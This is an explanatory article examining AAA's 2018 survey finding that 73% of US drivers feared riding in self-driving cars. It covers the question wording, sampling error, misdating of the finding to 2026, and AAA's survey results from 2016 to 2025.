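# AAA's finding that 73% of US drivers would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car

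## What AAA reported, and when

On 22 May 2018 the American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of US motoring clubs, reported that 73% of American drivers would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, one that drives itself without anyone on board having to watch the road. The share had been 63% in late 2017. AAA conducted the new survey in April 2018, the month after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

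The 73% figure comes from a survey of US drivers in the spring of 2018, though it is sometimes misdated to June 2026. In AAA's January 2025 survey, the share of drivers who were afraid was 61%, but AAA does not consider the two surveys' methods directly comparable.

AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reports that 20% of drivers surveyed would trust a self-driving vehicle and 7% were unsure. More women than men were afraid, 83% against 63%. The largest shift was among millennials, roughly the people born in the 1980s and 1990s, whose share of frightened drivers rose from 49% to 64%. In January, by contrast, AAA had counted 20 million more drivers willing to trust a self-driving car than a year before, with millennials "leading the way", as the Fortune reporter Korosec put it in *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars* (2018). Even after the rise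 in fear, millennials were less afraid than drivers as a whole.

AAA also found that 63% of drivers would feel less safe walking or cycling on a road with a self-driving vehicle. *Automated Vehicle Update*, a set of slides by Matt Nasworthy, who handled public affairs for one of AAA's clubs in Florida, reports that 26% thought it would make no difference, 9% would feel safer and 2% were unsure. The slides also report that 55% wanted "semi-autonomous" technology, which takes over some of the driving, in the next car they bought or leased, although 73% were afraid that same month to ride in a fully self-driving car.

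The figure 63% is easy to misquote because it has three meanings in the release. It is the share of drivers who were afraid in late 2017, the share of men who were afraid in April 2018, and the share of people who would feel less safe on foot or on a bicycle. The release also rounds 73% up to "three-quarters" and 63% up to "two-thirds". The Drive's *Most Americans Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars, AAA Says* dropped a word and reported that fear was "up 63 percent from AAA's last survey". The share of drivers who were afraid actually rose by ten percentage points, a relative increase of about 16%.

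### The June 2026 date

There is strong evidence that AAA released the finding in 2018. Korosec reported it in Fortune early on 22 May 2018, in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), and Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) followed the same day. The Florida version of the release is stamped 22 May but datelined 23 May, probably only because the local club sent it out a day after the head office did. AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) listed "April 2018" among the earlier editions of the survey.

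There is nothing comparable for June 2026. By the middle of that month, the front page of AAA's national newsroom had two June releases, one about highly rated hotels and restaurants and the other forecasting Fourth of July travel. At the end of August, the newest entry in AAA's list of fact sheets was from May and covered the range of electric and hybrid cars in hot and cold weather. CollisionWeek, a trade publication for the car-repair business, keeps a running archive of AAA news. Its entries from late March to 24 November 2026 are mostly about petrol prices and holiday traffic, and none is about a survey on self-driving cars. These lists may be incomplete, but a ten-point jump in fear would have been news and is unlikely to be missing from all three.

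Hawkins's May 2018 news article, *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, can look new because one website has reposted it under a page title that ends in "Breaking News & Latest Updates 2026". The article places the Uber crash "in March" and the survey in the first week of April, with no year for either. Only its comparison with late 2017 indicates when it was written.

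Insurance Journal still has its 2018 article online with the correct date under the headline. In June 2026, however, the links around it led to stories dated 1 and 2 June 2026, and a hurried reader or software that collects dates could easily mistake one of those dates for the article's. On the portal Sina, an account whose name means "daily news digest" posted *充满期待?大多数美国人不敢坐自动驾驶汽车* (每日新闻摘录, 2026), dated 4 June 2026. It reports AAA's "latest" finding as 78% of Americans not daring to ride in a self-driving car, but that figure is from early 2017.

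News from 2026 could have added to the confusion. On 11 June, the market-research firm J.D. Power issued a release about public trust in the technology, *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026). YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* also reports a recent figure of 73%, but it is the share of Britons who are uneasy about driverless cars. It is unclear which of these, if any, led to the June date.

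### AAA and its interest in the result

Motoring enthusiasts founded AAA in 1902 to press for better roads. It is now one of the largest membership organisations in North America, with more than 65 million members, nearly 58 million of them in the United States. AAA is a tax-paying, not-for-profit federation of clubs. The clubs sell roadside assistance, the product most Americans know, as well as travel, financial services and insurance, including car insurance under the AAA name.

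AAA's car insurance and roadside assistance businesses depend on people who own and drive cars. A member who gave up their car for self-driving taxis would need no car insurance. They would also get little from roadside assistance, since AAA's Auto Club Group, which serves Florida and much of the Midwest, doesn't cover taxis or ride-sharing vehicles. A sceptic could reasonably say that AAA has something to gain from drivers' reluctance.

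AAA also has money and reputation invested in self-driving vehicles, so it doesn't obviously want the public to stay afraid of them. Its club for northern California, Nevada and Utah took over running GoMentum Station, a test site it rents to the industry. *AAA and Gomentum Station announce exclusive partnership agreement*, from the Contra Costa Transportation Authority, describes a site with more than 20 miles of paved road, tunnels, railway crossings and a miniature city. AAA told its members that the club's innovation chief wanted the site to become "the premier proving ground" for the technology. The same club helped launch a self-driving shuttle in Las Vegas and worked on safety criteria with Torc, a developer of self-driving systems.

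AAA lobbies in Washington on roads, vehicle safety and travel taxes. It says it has no national political action committee (the usual American channel for campaign money) and gives nothing to candidates. Its demands in May 2018 were fairly modest. It supported testing self-driving systems in progressively harder conditions, "but not at the expense of safety", and Megan Foster, its director of federal affairs, called for safeguards for the people inside these vehicles and everyone who shares the road with them. AAA also asked carmakers to agree on common names for their driver-assistance features. Greg Brannon, its director of automotive engineering, complained that safety systems sometimes went by dozens of marketing names.

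AAA's 2019 release, which put fear at 71%, recommended hands-on experience and better education, both of which AAA's clubs were already providing. AAA's interest in these recommendations is a reason to read them with some care, but not much reason to doubt the 73% figure, whose reliability depends on how AAA chose its respondents and asked the question.

### Levels of automation

AAA's wish for common names is practical because people call very different machines "self-driving". Engineers sort these machines on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, which the standards body SAE International maintains.

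| Level | What the vehicle does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives warnings, or steps in for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Either steers or controls its speed | Drives, and handles everything else |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed together | Watches the road throughout and remains responsible |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when the system signals |
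| 4 | Drives itself within set limits, such as one city, and can stop safely without help | Nothing, inside those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere, at any time | Nothing |

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), AAA's research charity, has kept its definitions of the six levels of driving automation unchanged from year to year so that its survey results stay comparable. It warns that these definitions may not match SAE's 2021 revision of the standard.

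Driver assistance covers Levels 0 to 2. It includes automatic emergency braking, lane keeping and adaptive cruise control (which holds a set distance from the car in front). The human remains the driver however much the car does. These features are useful but inconsistent. In November 2026, AAA published tests of emergency braking at junctions on four new models. CollisionWeek reported that all four avoided every collision in a standard left-turn test, but three failed to prevent a crash when another vehicle turned into their path.

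A fully self-driving vehicle is one at Level 4 or 5. Level 3 is a borderline case, since the car drives but the person has to be ready to take over. A robotaxi is a self-driving vehicle that carries paying passengers. In practice it is Level 4, because it needs no driver but works only where its operator has decided it can. AAA's 73% figure is about riding in fully self-driving vehicles in general, not in any particular robotaxi service. Someone might refuse to ride in a car that goes anywhere by itself but accept a slow robotaxi ride across downtown Phoenix, or the reverse.

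Many people confuse driver assistance with self-driving. The Drive noted in 2018 that news reports often treated Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system, as self-driving, partly because of its name. In a later edition of AAA's survey, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car without any supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. AAA has made the same mistake. Nasworthy's slides list four fatal accidents as self-driving crashes that affected drivers' attitudes, but three of them involved Teslas. If an AAA spokesman confused the two, some of the drivers who answered the survey in April 2018 probably did too.

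### What there was to ride in

Hardly anyone who answered that survey had been in a self-driving vehicle, because almost none were available to ride in. Uber had been testing in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto, but stopped in all four cities after the fatal crash. Las Vegas had a pilot shuttle on public streets. In northern California, a small driverless shuttle from EasyMile had moved from the GoMentum track to a nearby business park. Even in March 2019, Insurance Journal (2019) described self-driving companies as only "starting to engage with the public", and an industry-backed education group was still promising its first test rides to consumers, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The American public is still very afraid of self-driving cars, survey finds* (2019).

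By late 2026, a ride in a self-driving car is an ordinary purchase in some American cities. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, runs robotaxis in several of them and in February opened its service to selected riders in four more. But the AAA Foundation's *Perceptions and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Vehicle Automation* (2026) still described automated driving as something that companies were introducing step by step in "limited commercial applications". In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), more than nine in ten US adults said they had never taken such a ride.

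## How the survey produced the 73%

AAA telephoned about a thousand adults and asked them, among other things, about riding in a self-driving vehicle. In its May 2018 release, AAA published the answers but not the question, so readers have to infer the wording from the phrases AAA used in other years.

### The question

The closest evidence of the question's wording comes from the first edition of the survey. Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) described people as afraid to let an autonomous vehicle "drive itself with them in it". AAA's *Three-Quarters of Americans “Afraid” to Ride in a Self-Driving Vehicle* (2016) reported that one in five would "trust an autonomous vehicle to drive itself". AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) used almost the same words for trust and described the remaining people as unsure how they felt. AAA probably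 asked whether people would trust a vehicle to drive itself with them inside or would be afraid to let it, and recorded a third answer for those who couldn't say. The three shares from April 2018 add up to 100%, which leaves no share for a fourth answer.

It is less certain that the questionnaire included the "too" in "too afraid to ride". AAA wrote "afraid" in 2016, and AAA (2017) and AAA (2019) both have "would be afraid". The "too" appears in the May 2018 release and may have come from the press office. It changes the meaning quite a lot, because someone who is merely afraid might still ride.

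AAA also changed how it described the purpose of the question. Nasworthy's slides say the 2018 survey aimed to learn whether drivers were "comfortable with the idea" of riding in a fully self-driving car, and the 2017 fact sheet used the same phrase. By 2019 the stated aim was to learn whether drivers "fear riding" in one. These phrases describe what AAA wanted to know and aren't the wording interviewers read out. Still, a person who feels slightly uneasy isn't comfortable, but might find "afraid" too strong a word.

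### The people who answered

Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans* reports that the April survey reached 1,014 people on mobile phones and landlines from 5 to 8 April 2018. The margin of error was plus or minus 4 percentage points. Korosec reported that the late-2017 survey, which produced the 63%, covered 1,004 adults from separate random samples of landline and mobile numbers.

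AAA described its telephone method most fully in the next edition, for January 2019. The April 2018 survey very probably worked the same way, since it used the same kinds of phone and a sample of almost the same size. The 2019 edition was an omnibus survey, in which a research firm asks the same people several clients' questions in one call. AAA combined landline and mobile numbers to avoid missing adults who rely on a mobile. It then weighted the answers by age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, education and type of phone, so that people from groups underrepresented in the sample counted for more.

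It is unclear whether the 73% describes drivers or all adults. AAA gave the fear figure for "American drivers" but, in the next sentence of the release, gave the share who would feel less safe on foot or on a bicycle for "U.S. adults". Nasworthy's slides use "drivers" for both. The 1,014 people surveyed were adults. If AAA asked only those who drove about fear, or counted only their answers, the 73% is based on fewer than 1,014 people. If it used "drivers" loosely to mean everyone surveyed, the figure is correct but mislabeled. The arithmetic below is done both ways.

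### Could the rise be chance?

If AAA had called a different 1,014 people that week, it would have got a slightly different percentage. Statisticians measure the typical size of this variation with the standard error. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, the standard error is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share giving the answer and n is the number of people.

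The standard error for April 2018 is √(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 1,014), or about 1.4 percentage points. For late 2017 it is √(0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 1,004), or about 1.5 points. Sampling error in both surveys affects the rise from 63% to 73%, so the standard error of the rise is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 2.1 points.

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of an estimate will contain the true value in about 95 surveys out of 100. Here that range is 4 points either way, so the 95% range for the 10-point rise is 6 to 14 points. If opinion hadn't changed between the two surveys, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 500,000 such pairs of surveys.

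Weighting makes AAA's sample less precise than a simple random sample of the same size. Suppose people under 45 are half of all adults but only 250 of the 1,000 who answer the phone. To restore the balance, each of the 250 counts as two people and each of the other 750 as two-thirds of a person. A few unusual answers from the younger group can then shift the overall result. The design effect measures this loss of precision. With weights like these, it is the number of respondents times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. In this example it is 1.33, so the 1,000 interviews are about as precise as 750 from a simple random sample.

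AAA's own margins give a rough idea of its design effect. A simple random sample of 1,014 has a margin of at most 3.1 points, and AAA stated 4. The ratio of the two, squared, is about 1.7. Since 4 is a rounded number, the design effect could be anything from 1.3 to 2.1. (In January 2017 AAA had stated a margin of 3 points for 1,012 people. The samples were practically the same size, so the later margin probably allows for weighting and the earlier one doesn't.)

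A design effect of 2 is therefore a cautious choice. It multiplies the standard error of the rise by √2, to 2.9 points, and widens the interval to between 4 and 16 points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 1,500 tries. The design effect would have to be above 6 for the interval to reach zero, and AAA's stated margin gives no indication of a value close to that.

Readers can calculate the margin of error on the change between two surveys from the published margins alone. If each survey has a margin of 4 points, the margin on the change is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, and the 10-point change is well above that. Simply adding the two margins to get 8 would overstate the uncertainty, because the two surveys are unlikely to miss by the full amount in opposite directions.

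The table repeats the calculation for smaller groups. AAA didn't publish their sizes, so the figures of 800 drivers and 250 or 150 millennials in each survey are assumptions.

| Group | People in each survey | Measured rise | Interval, simple random sample | Interval, design effect of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone interviewed | About 1,000 | 10 points | 6 to 14 | 4 to 16 |
| Drivers only | 800 (assumed) | 10 points | 5 to 15 | 4 to 16 |
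| Millennials | 250 (assumed) | 15 points | 6 to 24 | 3 to 27 |
| Millennials | 150 (assumed) | 15 points | 4 to 26 | −1 to 31 |

It matters little whether the base was drivers or adults, because losing a fifth of the sample hardly changes the confidence interval. The share who were afraid rose among both women (73% to 83%) and men (52% to 63%). With about 500 women and 500 men in each survey and a design effect of 2, neither increase has a confidence interval that includes zero.

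The calculation rules out chance in who was phoned as a sensible explanation for the ten-point rise, but it doesn't establish whether the Uber crash caused it. Kelley Coyner, who ran a company that helps towns deploy self-driving fleets, told Government Technology that rises and falls like this usually come "without explanation", and called the survey instructive but not conclusive.

### The jump among millennials

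AAA presented the millennials' 15-point rise as the largest of any generation, but the table shows that this figure is imprecise. If each survey included 250 millennials, the true rise could be anywhere from 3 to 27 points, and if each included only 150, there might have been no rise.

AAA also compared millennials with other drivers, and that comparison is even less certain. If millennials were a quarter of the sample and the share who were afraid rose by 15 points, the share among everyone else must have risen by about 8 points to give 10 overall, a gap of roughly 7 points. The standard error of that gap is about 5 points even for a simple random sample, so the 95% interval runs from −3 to 16. Fear may therefore have risen more among millennials than among other drivers, by the same amount, or by slightly less.

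The 15-point rise looks too big for two other reasons. AAA singled out the generation whose fear changed most, and the largest of several noisy changes is usually an overestimate. Fear among millennials had also dropped from 73% to 49% during 2017, a much steeper fall than among drivers as a whole. If the late-2017 survey happened to reach unusually relaxed millennials, it would exaggerate both the fall and the rebound.

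The survey gives little reason to think millennials were a special case, but commentators quickly offered explanations for the jump. An AAA spokesman suggested to Government Technology that millennials were more engaged with the technology, and Coyner suggested that they wanted to keep the right to drive. Both explanations are plausible.

### Fear, distrust and refusal

A margin of error covers only the error that comes from chance in who is sampled. The polling company Gallup (2018), which ran its own telephone survey on driverless cars later that April, included the standard warning that question wording and "practical difficulties" can also add error or bias, and calling 100,000 people instead of 1,014 would not fix either problem.

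The main difficulty with AAA's question is that a driver can both fear and trust a self-driving car, or do neither. Many nervous flyers board because they trust the pilot and believe, correctly, that the plane will land. A driver who felt that way about self-driving cars would have had to choose between reporting the fear and reporting the trust. Another driver might think the software is poor and see no reason to use it, but not be frightened. That driver doesn't trust the car, and "afraid" may have been the closest answer available.

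Other surveys measure these attitudes separately. *Adopting AI* (2023), a study of attitudes to AI in several fields, asked how concerned people were about the safety of autonomous vehicles and, separately, how likely they would be to ride in one. Each question had four possible answers, so a respondent could be very concerned and still somewhat likely to ride. These questions are also flawed, because three of the four answers to the first express some concern and neither question offers "don't know". The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety also separates willingness to adopt the technology, perceived safety, trust and concern in its yearly survey.

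*Consumer Acceptance on the Road to Autonomy* (Averella, 2018), a set of slides from AAA's Mid-Atlantic club, reports a question that came closer to measuring refusal. The question was about riding in a driverless vehicle, bus or shuttle, and was apparently put to people in Maryland. Of those who answered, 17% said yes, 75% said no and 7% were not sure. That is close to the national split of 20, 73 and 7, and might mean that most people who say they are afraid would also decline to ride. But the slides give neither the exact question nor the number of people who answered.

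AAA Carolinas' *High-profile crashes put a dent in consumer acceptance* (2018) reports two 73% figures that are easy to confuse. The first is the national share of drivers who would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The second, in the next paragraph, comes from AAA Carolinas' own social media survey, in which 73% said they would not ride in one. The respondents were people who happened to see the survey online and chose to answer, so the matching result is probably a coincidence and does not confirm the national figure.

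### The vehicle people had in mind

Almost nobody had been in a fully self-driving vehicle in 2018, so AAA was asking drivers about one they had to imagine. Dan Sperling, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, told Reuters that the answers to a similar poll rested largely on "zero knowledge and zero experience" and were mostly a visceral reaction to something people had read about.

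The kind of ride people imagine can make a large difference to their answers. In January 2019, AAA found that 71% of drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In the same survey, 53% were comfortable with such vehicles as low-speed people movers at airports and theme parks. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of drivers must have given both answers. They weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, because they may have pictured a car on the motorway for the first question, while the second specified a slow shuttle. Only 19% were comfortable with self-driving vehicles carrying their children or other loved ones.

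AAA's terms probably confused some respondents. In its January 2017 survey, "autonomous technology" meant driver assistance features such as automatic emergency braking, but the same people also had to answer questions about self-driving cars. By 2018 AAA had switched to "semi-autonomous" for the assistance features and "fully self-driving" for self-driving cars. These terms are clearer, but listeners still had to know what "fully" adds.

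Pollsters can define a self-driving car before asking about it. In a phone poll, Gallup told people to think of "cars that use technology to drive and do not need a human driver". AAA's research charity, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, went further because it had found in focus groups that people understood little about automated vehicles. Before people answered the 2018 survey, the Foundation told them to watch a video on the levels of automation, which *Users’ Understanding of Automated Vehicles and Perception to Improve Traffic Safety* (2019) describes. In its later analyses, the Foundation counted only licensed drivers who said they understood at least some things about automation.

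A survey that first shows people a video on automation Levels 0 to 5 and drops everyone who feels lost gets better-informed answers, but its respondents are less typical of American drivers. It will also miss many of the people a robotaxi company would have to win over. AAA's telephone question recorded how people reacted without an explanation, which is arguably the right thing to measure if the aim is to learn how the public feels. The answers are a poor guide to what the same people would think after an explanation or a ride.

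### "Unsure" and the live interviewer

Only 7% of drivers were unsure in April 2018, but 28% were when AAA moved to a mostly online panel in January 2020.

The way AAA collected the answers may explain much of that difference. More people choose "don't know" when it is offered openly than when they have to volunteer it. A survey on a screen can list "unsure" beside the other answers, while phone interviewers often read out only the substantive choices and accept "I don't know" if the person insists. If AAA's interviewers did that, some of the 73% were people with no settled view who said "afraid" because it seemed the safer of two answers. But opinion may also have changed between 2018 and 2020, and AAA itself advised against comparing the results directly. The difference suggests that some of the 73% were undecided, but it can't show how many.

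A live interviewer can affect the answers in other ways. People tend to give a stranger the answer that makes them look good. Some, particularly men, may not have admitted to being afraid of a car, which would make 73% too low. Others may have thought it responsible to express caution a few weeks after a test car had killed a pedestrian, which would make it too high. People who hear a list also tend to favor the last item, because they remember it best, so it matters whether the interviewer said "trust" or "afraid" second.

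Pollsters can test for effects like these by giving random halves of a sample different versions of a question. Gallup split its sample for two of its questions that April. If AAA had asked half its respondents whether they would be afraid to ride and the other half whether they would be willing to, the difference would have shown how much of the 73% depended on the word "afraid".

### Why the question is still useful

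Still, the question has merits. It is short, and a person with no technical knowledge can easily answer it over the phone. Asking about fear also makes sense, because a person's first decision about getting into a driverless car probably depends more on feeling than on an estimate of crash rates.

The survey's main strength is that AAA repeated it. According to Lake County News' *Consumer trust in autonomous vehicles slips* (2018), AAA "asked the same question" in the survey that gave 63% and the one that gave 73%. Both times it telephoned about a thousand adults on landlines and mobiles. A bias that was the same in both surveys would not affect the difference between their results. If the wording led 10 in every 100 people to say "afraid" when they were merely doubtful, the true shares would be 53% and 63%, but the rise would still be ten points.

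Comparing the December and April results works only if the bias was the same in both. News of a death might have made doubtful people more willing to choose "afraid" in April, in which case part of the rise would be a change in how people used the word. That change would still be a reaction to the news rather than sampling error.

AAA changed its question about sharing the road with self-driving cars between surveys. In January 2017 it asked about sharing the road while driving a regular car, and 54% said they would feel less safe. In April 2018 it asked about doing so while walking or cycling, and 63% said they would feel less safe. The nine-point increase could come from the crash or from the changed question, since pedestrians and cyclists have less protection than people in cars.

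## AAA's figures from 2016 to 2025

AAA ran its annual survey eleven times between 2016 and January 2025, by telephone until 2019 and mostly online since then. The last column of the table shows the share of people who were afraid, excluding those who were unsure.

| Survey | Method | Afraid | Would trust | Unsure | Afraid, among those with an opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Telephone | 75% | 20% | 5%* | 79% |
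| January 2017 | Telephone | 78% | 19% | 4% | 80% |
| December 2017 | Telephone | 63% | – | – | – |
| April 2018 | Telephone | 73% | 20% | 7% | 78% |
| January 2019 | Telephone | 71% | – | – | – |
| January 2020 | Panel | 60%* | 12% | 28% | 83% |
| January 2021 | Panel | 54% | 14% | 32% | 79% |
| January 2022 | Panel | 55% | 15% | 30%* | 79% |
| January 2023 | Panel | 68% | 9% | 23% | 88% |
| January 2024 | Panel | 66% | 9% | 25% | 88% |
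| January 2025 | Panel | 61% | 13% | 26% | 82% |

Asterisks mark shares that come from subtracting the other two from 100%. The January 2017 shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

AAA often rounds its results in announcements. In 2016 it reported that three in four drivers were afraid and one in five would trust the car, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Study: Most Americans are afraid of self-driving cars* gave the exact percentages. AAA's *More Americans Willing to Ride in Fully Self-Driving Cars* (2018) gives the 78% for January 2017 and reports the fall to 63%. For 2022, AAA's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* (2023) gives the 55%, and Kelley Blue Book's *Survey: 13% Would Trust a Self-Driving Car* gives the 15%. Both figures are consistent with AutoVision News' *AAA Study Finds Consumer Skepticism Toward Autonomous Driving Features Justified*, which put the share who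 were afraid or unsure that year at about 85%.

### The telephone surveys

The 73% AAA found in April 2018 is the middle value of its five telephone surveys. Two earlier surveys found more fear, and the surveys of December 2017 and January 2019 found less. AAA correctly reported that fear had risen from 63% in late 2017, but 63% was the lowest figure in its telephone surveys. The rise to 73% was closer to a return to the usual level than to a record, though a reader told only that fear was "up from 63%" could easily miss this.

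Between January and December 2017, fear fell in every group for which AAA gave a comparison: from 85% to 73% among women, from 69% to 52% among men and from 85% to 68% among baby boomers. The share of drivers who felt less safe sharing the road with a self-driving car also fell, from 54% to 46%. This second drop may not be further evidence of a real change in mood, because the same thousand or so people answered both questions, and an unusually relaxed sample would have lowered both figures.

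AAA reported that the number of drivers who would trust a self-driving car grew by 20 million in the year to December 2017, but it didn't publish their share. The United States had about 225 million licensed drivers, so the increase was about nine percentage points, which would put trust near 28% and leave about 9% unsure. If that estimate is right, trust then fell by about eight points by April 2018, and most of the ten-point rise in fear corresponds to a loss of trust rather than to unsure people making up their minds.

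In January 2019, 71% of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. AAA described this as similar to April 2018, and the two-point difference is well within the margin of error. In the same fact sheet, AAA wrote that feelings had "remained mostly unchanged" since 2016 but also that they had "fluctuated", probably with the kind of information people were getting. Both descriptions are fair, since four of the five telephone results are between 71% and 78% and the other is 63%.

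### The change of method in 2020

In January 2020 AAA switched from telephoning random numbers to surveying a probability-based panel, a standing group of respondents recruited by random selection. The panel covers about 97% of US households. Most members answer online, and those without internet access answer by phone. AAA warned that the new results were "not directly comparable" with those of earlier years.

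AAA's clubs disagree about when its survey figures stopped being comparable with those from earlier years. The Oregon and Idaho club wrote in 2023 that the figures were not comparable with those from before 2020, while *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* (Puma, 2023), an article for a New York club, dated the change to 2021. The earlier date is more likely, because AAA described the 2020 and 2021 panels in the same terms, and its *Most Americans Not Ready for Self-Driving Cars* (2021) called that year's 14% trust figure "similar to last year's results".

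AAA announced no figure for fear in 2020. *Self-Driving Cars Stuck in Neutral on the Road to Acceptance* (2020) led with the 12% of drivers who would trust a self-driving car and the 28% who didn't know how they felt. Subtracting both from 100% leaves 60% afraid, 11 points below the telephone result of a year earlier. There is little reason to think drivers had become less afraid, even though fear drops sharply in 2020 when the whole series is plotted as a single line. Trust was also lower, at 12% compared with 20% in April 2018.

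The unsure group had grown at the expense of the other two groups. Between 4% and 7% of drivers were unsure in the telephone surveys for which the share is known, compared with 23% to 32% in the panel surveys. Much of that difference may come from the switch from telephone to screen.

Excluding drivers who were unsure, the share who were afraid was slightly higher in January 2025 than in April 2018, even though the share of all drivers who were afraid fell by 12 points. In 2018, 73% were afraid and 20% would trust a self-driving car, so 78% of those with an opinion were afraid (73 ÷ 93). In 2025, 61% were afraid and 13% would trust one, so 82% of those with an opinion were afraid (61 ÷ 74).

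This comparison assumes that the extra unsure people on the panel would have split between "afraid" and "trust" in the same proportion as everyone else if an interviewer had phoned them. The result depends heavily on this assumption, and AAA would have had to run both methods side by side to test it. The unsure share was 19 points higher in 2025 than in April 2018. Fear in 2025 would have been 80% if all of those extra people had said "afraid" on the phone, and 61% if they had all said "trust". It would have matched the 73% of April 2018 if 12 of the 19 points, or about 63%, had gone to "afraid".

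Undecided people probably lean towards caution, so 63% is believable, but so are 50% and 80%. Even if the assumption holds, the gap between 78% and 82% could be due to chance, because its margin of error is roughly five points. AAA's annual survey therefore can't show whether drivers were more or less afraid in 2025 than in April 2018.

The last column of the table, which covers only people with an opinion, shows the overall trend better. Where AAA's figures allow the calculation, the result stays between 78% and 83% from 2016 to 2022, rises to 88% in 2023 and 2024, and then falls back to 82%. Apart from the dip in late 2017, the balance between fear and trust in this group was much steadier than the headline figures.

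### The panel surveys

Fear was lowest in January 2021, at 54%. The COVID-19 pandemic, which might have made a taxi without a driver seem safer, doesn't explain much of this. AutoInc.'s *AAA: Today’s vehicle technology must walk so self-driving cars can run* (2021) reports that the pandemic made 21% of respondents more likely to use a self-driving vehicle instead of public transport and 18% less likely, while 42% said it made no difference. For ride-hailing, 19% were more likely and 19% less likely. The low figure is due more to the share who were unsure, which was the highest in the series at 32%.

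The share of drivers who were afraid rose from 55% in January 2022 to 68% in January 2023, the largest rise in the series. AAA called this "a 13% jump", meaning 13 percentage points. The share who trusted self-driving cars fell by six points, and the share who were unsure fell by seven.

Greg Brannon, by then AAA's director of automotive research, told Puma that AAA had not expected "such a dramatic decline in trust". He linked it to well-known crashes in which people had relied too heavily on the technology already in their cars, and Marie Dodds of the Oregon and Idaho club gave the same explanation. That technology was driver assistance, so if Brannon and Dodds were right, many people were judging fully self-driving vehicles by the failures of a different product. AAA's survey didn't test this explanation.

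AAA may also have changed whose answers it counted. In 2021 it reported a sample of 1,010 adults and mentioned no exclusions. In 2023 it interviewed 1,140 adults, of whom 949 "qualified for the study", and in 2024 and 2025 it again left out between a sixth and a fifth of the people it had interviewed. AAA didn't explain how people qualified, but presumably it kept only drivers.

A new filter could explain part of the 2023 jump, but not all of it. Suppose 55% of all adults were still afraid in 2023. Even if none of the 191 people AAA left out had been afraid, about 66% of the rest would have been, which is still less than 68%. Some of the excluded people were surely afraid, so the filter's effect was probably much smaller.

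A year later, fear had hardly changed. Carey reported in *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* that 66% of drivers were afraid and 25% were unsure. Some drivers were also still confused about what they could buy. Four in ten either believed that a car that would drive itself while they slept was on sale or weren't sure, although no such car was.

### The 2025 edition

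AAA interviewed 1,095 adults from 9 to 13 January 2025 and counted the answers of 888. InsideEVs reported that 61% were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust one. Puma (2025), in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, rounded the 61% to "6 in 10".

Fear was five points lower in 2025 than in 2024, but the margin of error on that change is about six points, so fear may not have fallen at all. Trust rose from 9% to 13%, a change close to the margin of error, which is narrower for small percentages. Kelley Blue Book called the rise good news for companies trying to win people over to the technology. Trust was higher than in the two previous years but still below its 2022 level of 15%.

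Two other figures from the 2025 edition are easy to misread. A second 13% is the share of drivers who thought carmakers should prioritise developing self-driving vehicles. That share had fallen from 18% in 2022, while trust had just gone up. Better safety systems were a priority for 78%. AAA's Idaho office also described 87% of drivers as sceptical in *For Many Americans, Concept of Self-Driving Is Cause for Concern*. This figure combines drivers who were afraid with those who were unsure, and the equivalent for April 2018 is 80%, not 73%.

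AAA also asked about robotaxis, which were carrying passengers in several large cities by then. It found that 74% of drivers had heard of them and 53% would not choose to ride in one. Millennials and Generation X were more open to riding in one than baby boomers, but most of the younger drivers also said they wouldn't.

It is unclear whether the 53% who refused to ride in a robotaxi are a share of all drivers or only of the 74% who had heard of robotaxis. If they are a share of all drivers, at least 8% of drivers were afraid of self-driving vehicles but had not ruled out a robotaxi, since 61% were afraid. If AAA asked only the 74%, about 39% of all drivers refused, and the gap between fear and refusal was much larger. Either way, more drivers were afraid than had decided against a ride.

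No 2026 edition of the survey has been found. AAA has usually interviewed people in January and published the results by the spring. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026), a Scripps News story published on 1 October 2026, describes Americans in its summary as possibly "warming up to self-driving cars". Neither the headline nor the summary names a pollster, so the story is not evidence that AAA had published new figures.

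### The AAA Foundation's survey

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, AAA's research charity, has a separate set of figures that avoids the 2020 break. It has asked the same questions about automation every summer since 2019, always online. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, published in April 2026, combines seven years of answers from the Foundation's Traffic Safety Culture Index.

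The Foundation draws respondents from a probability-based panel of people aged 16 and over, and provides internet access or a device to households that need one. After an explanatory video and screening for licensed drivers with some understanding of the subject, about 2,000 people remain each year, nearly 14,000 in total. Some households took part in several years, so the researchers randomly chose one response from each to avoid counting the same people more than once.

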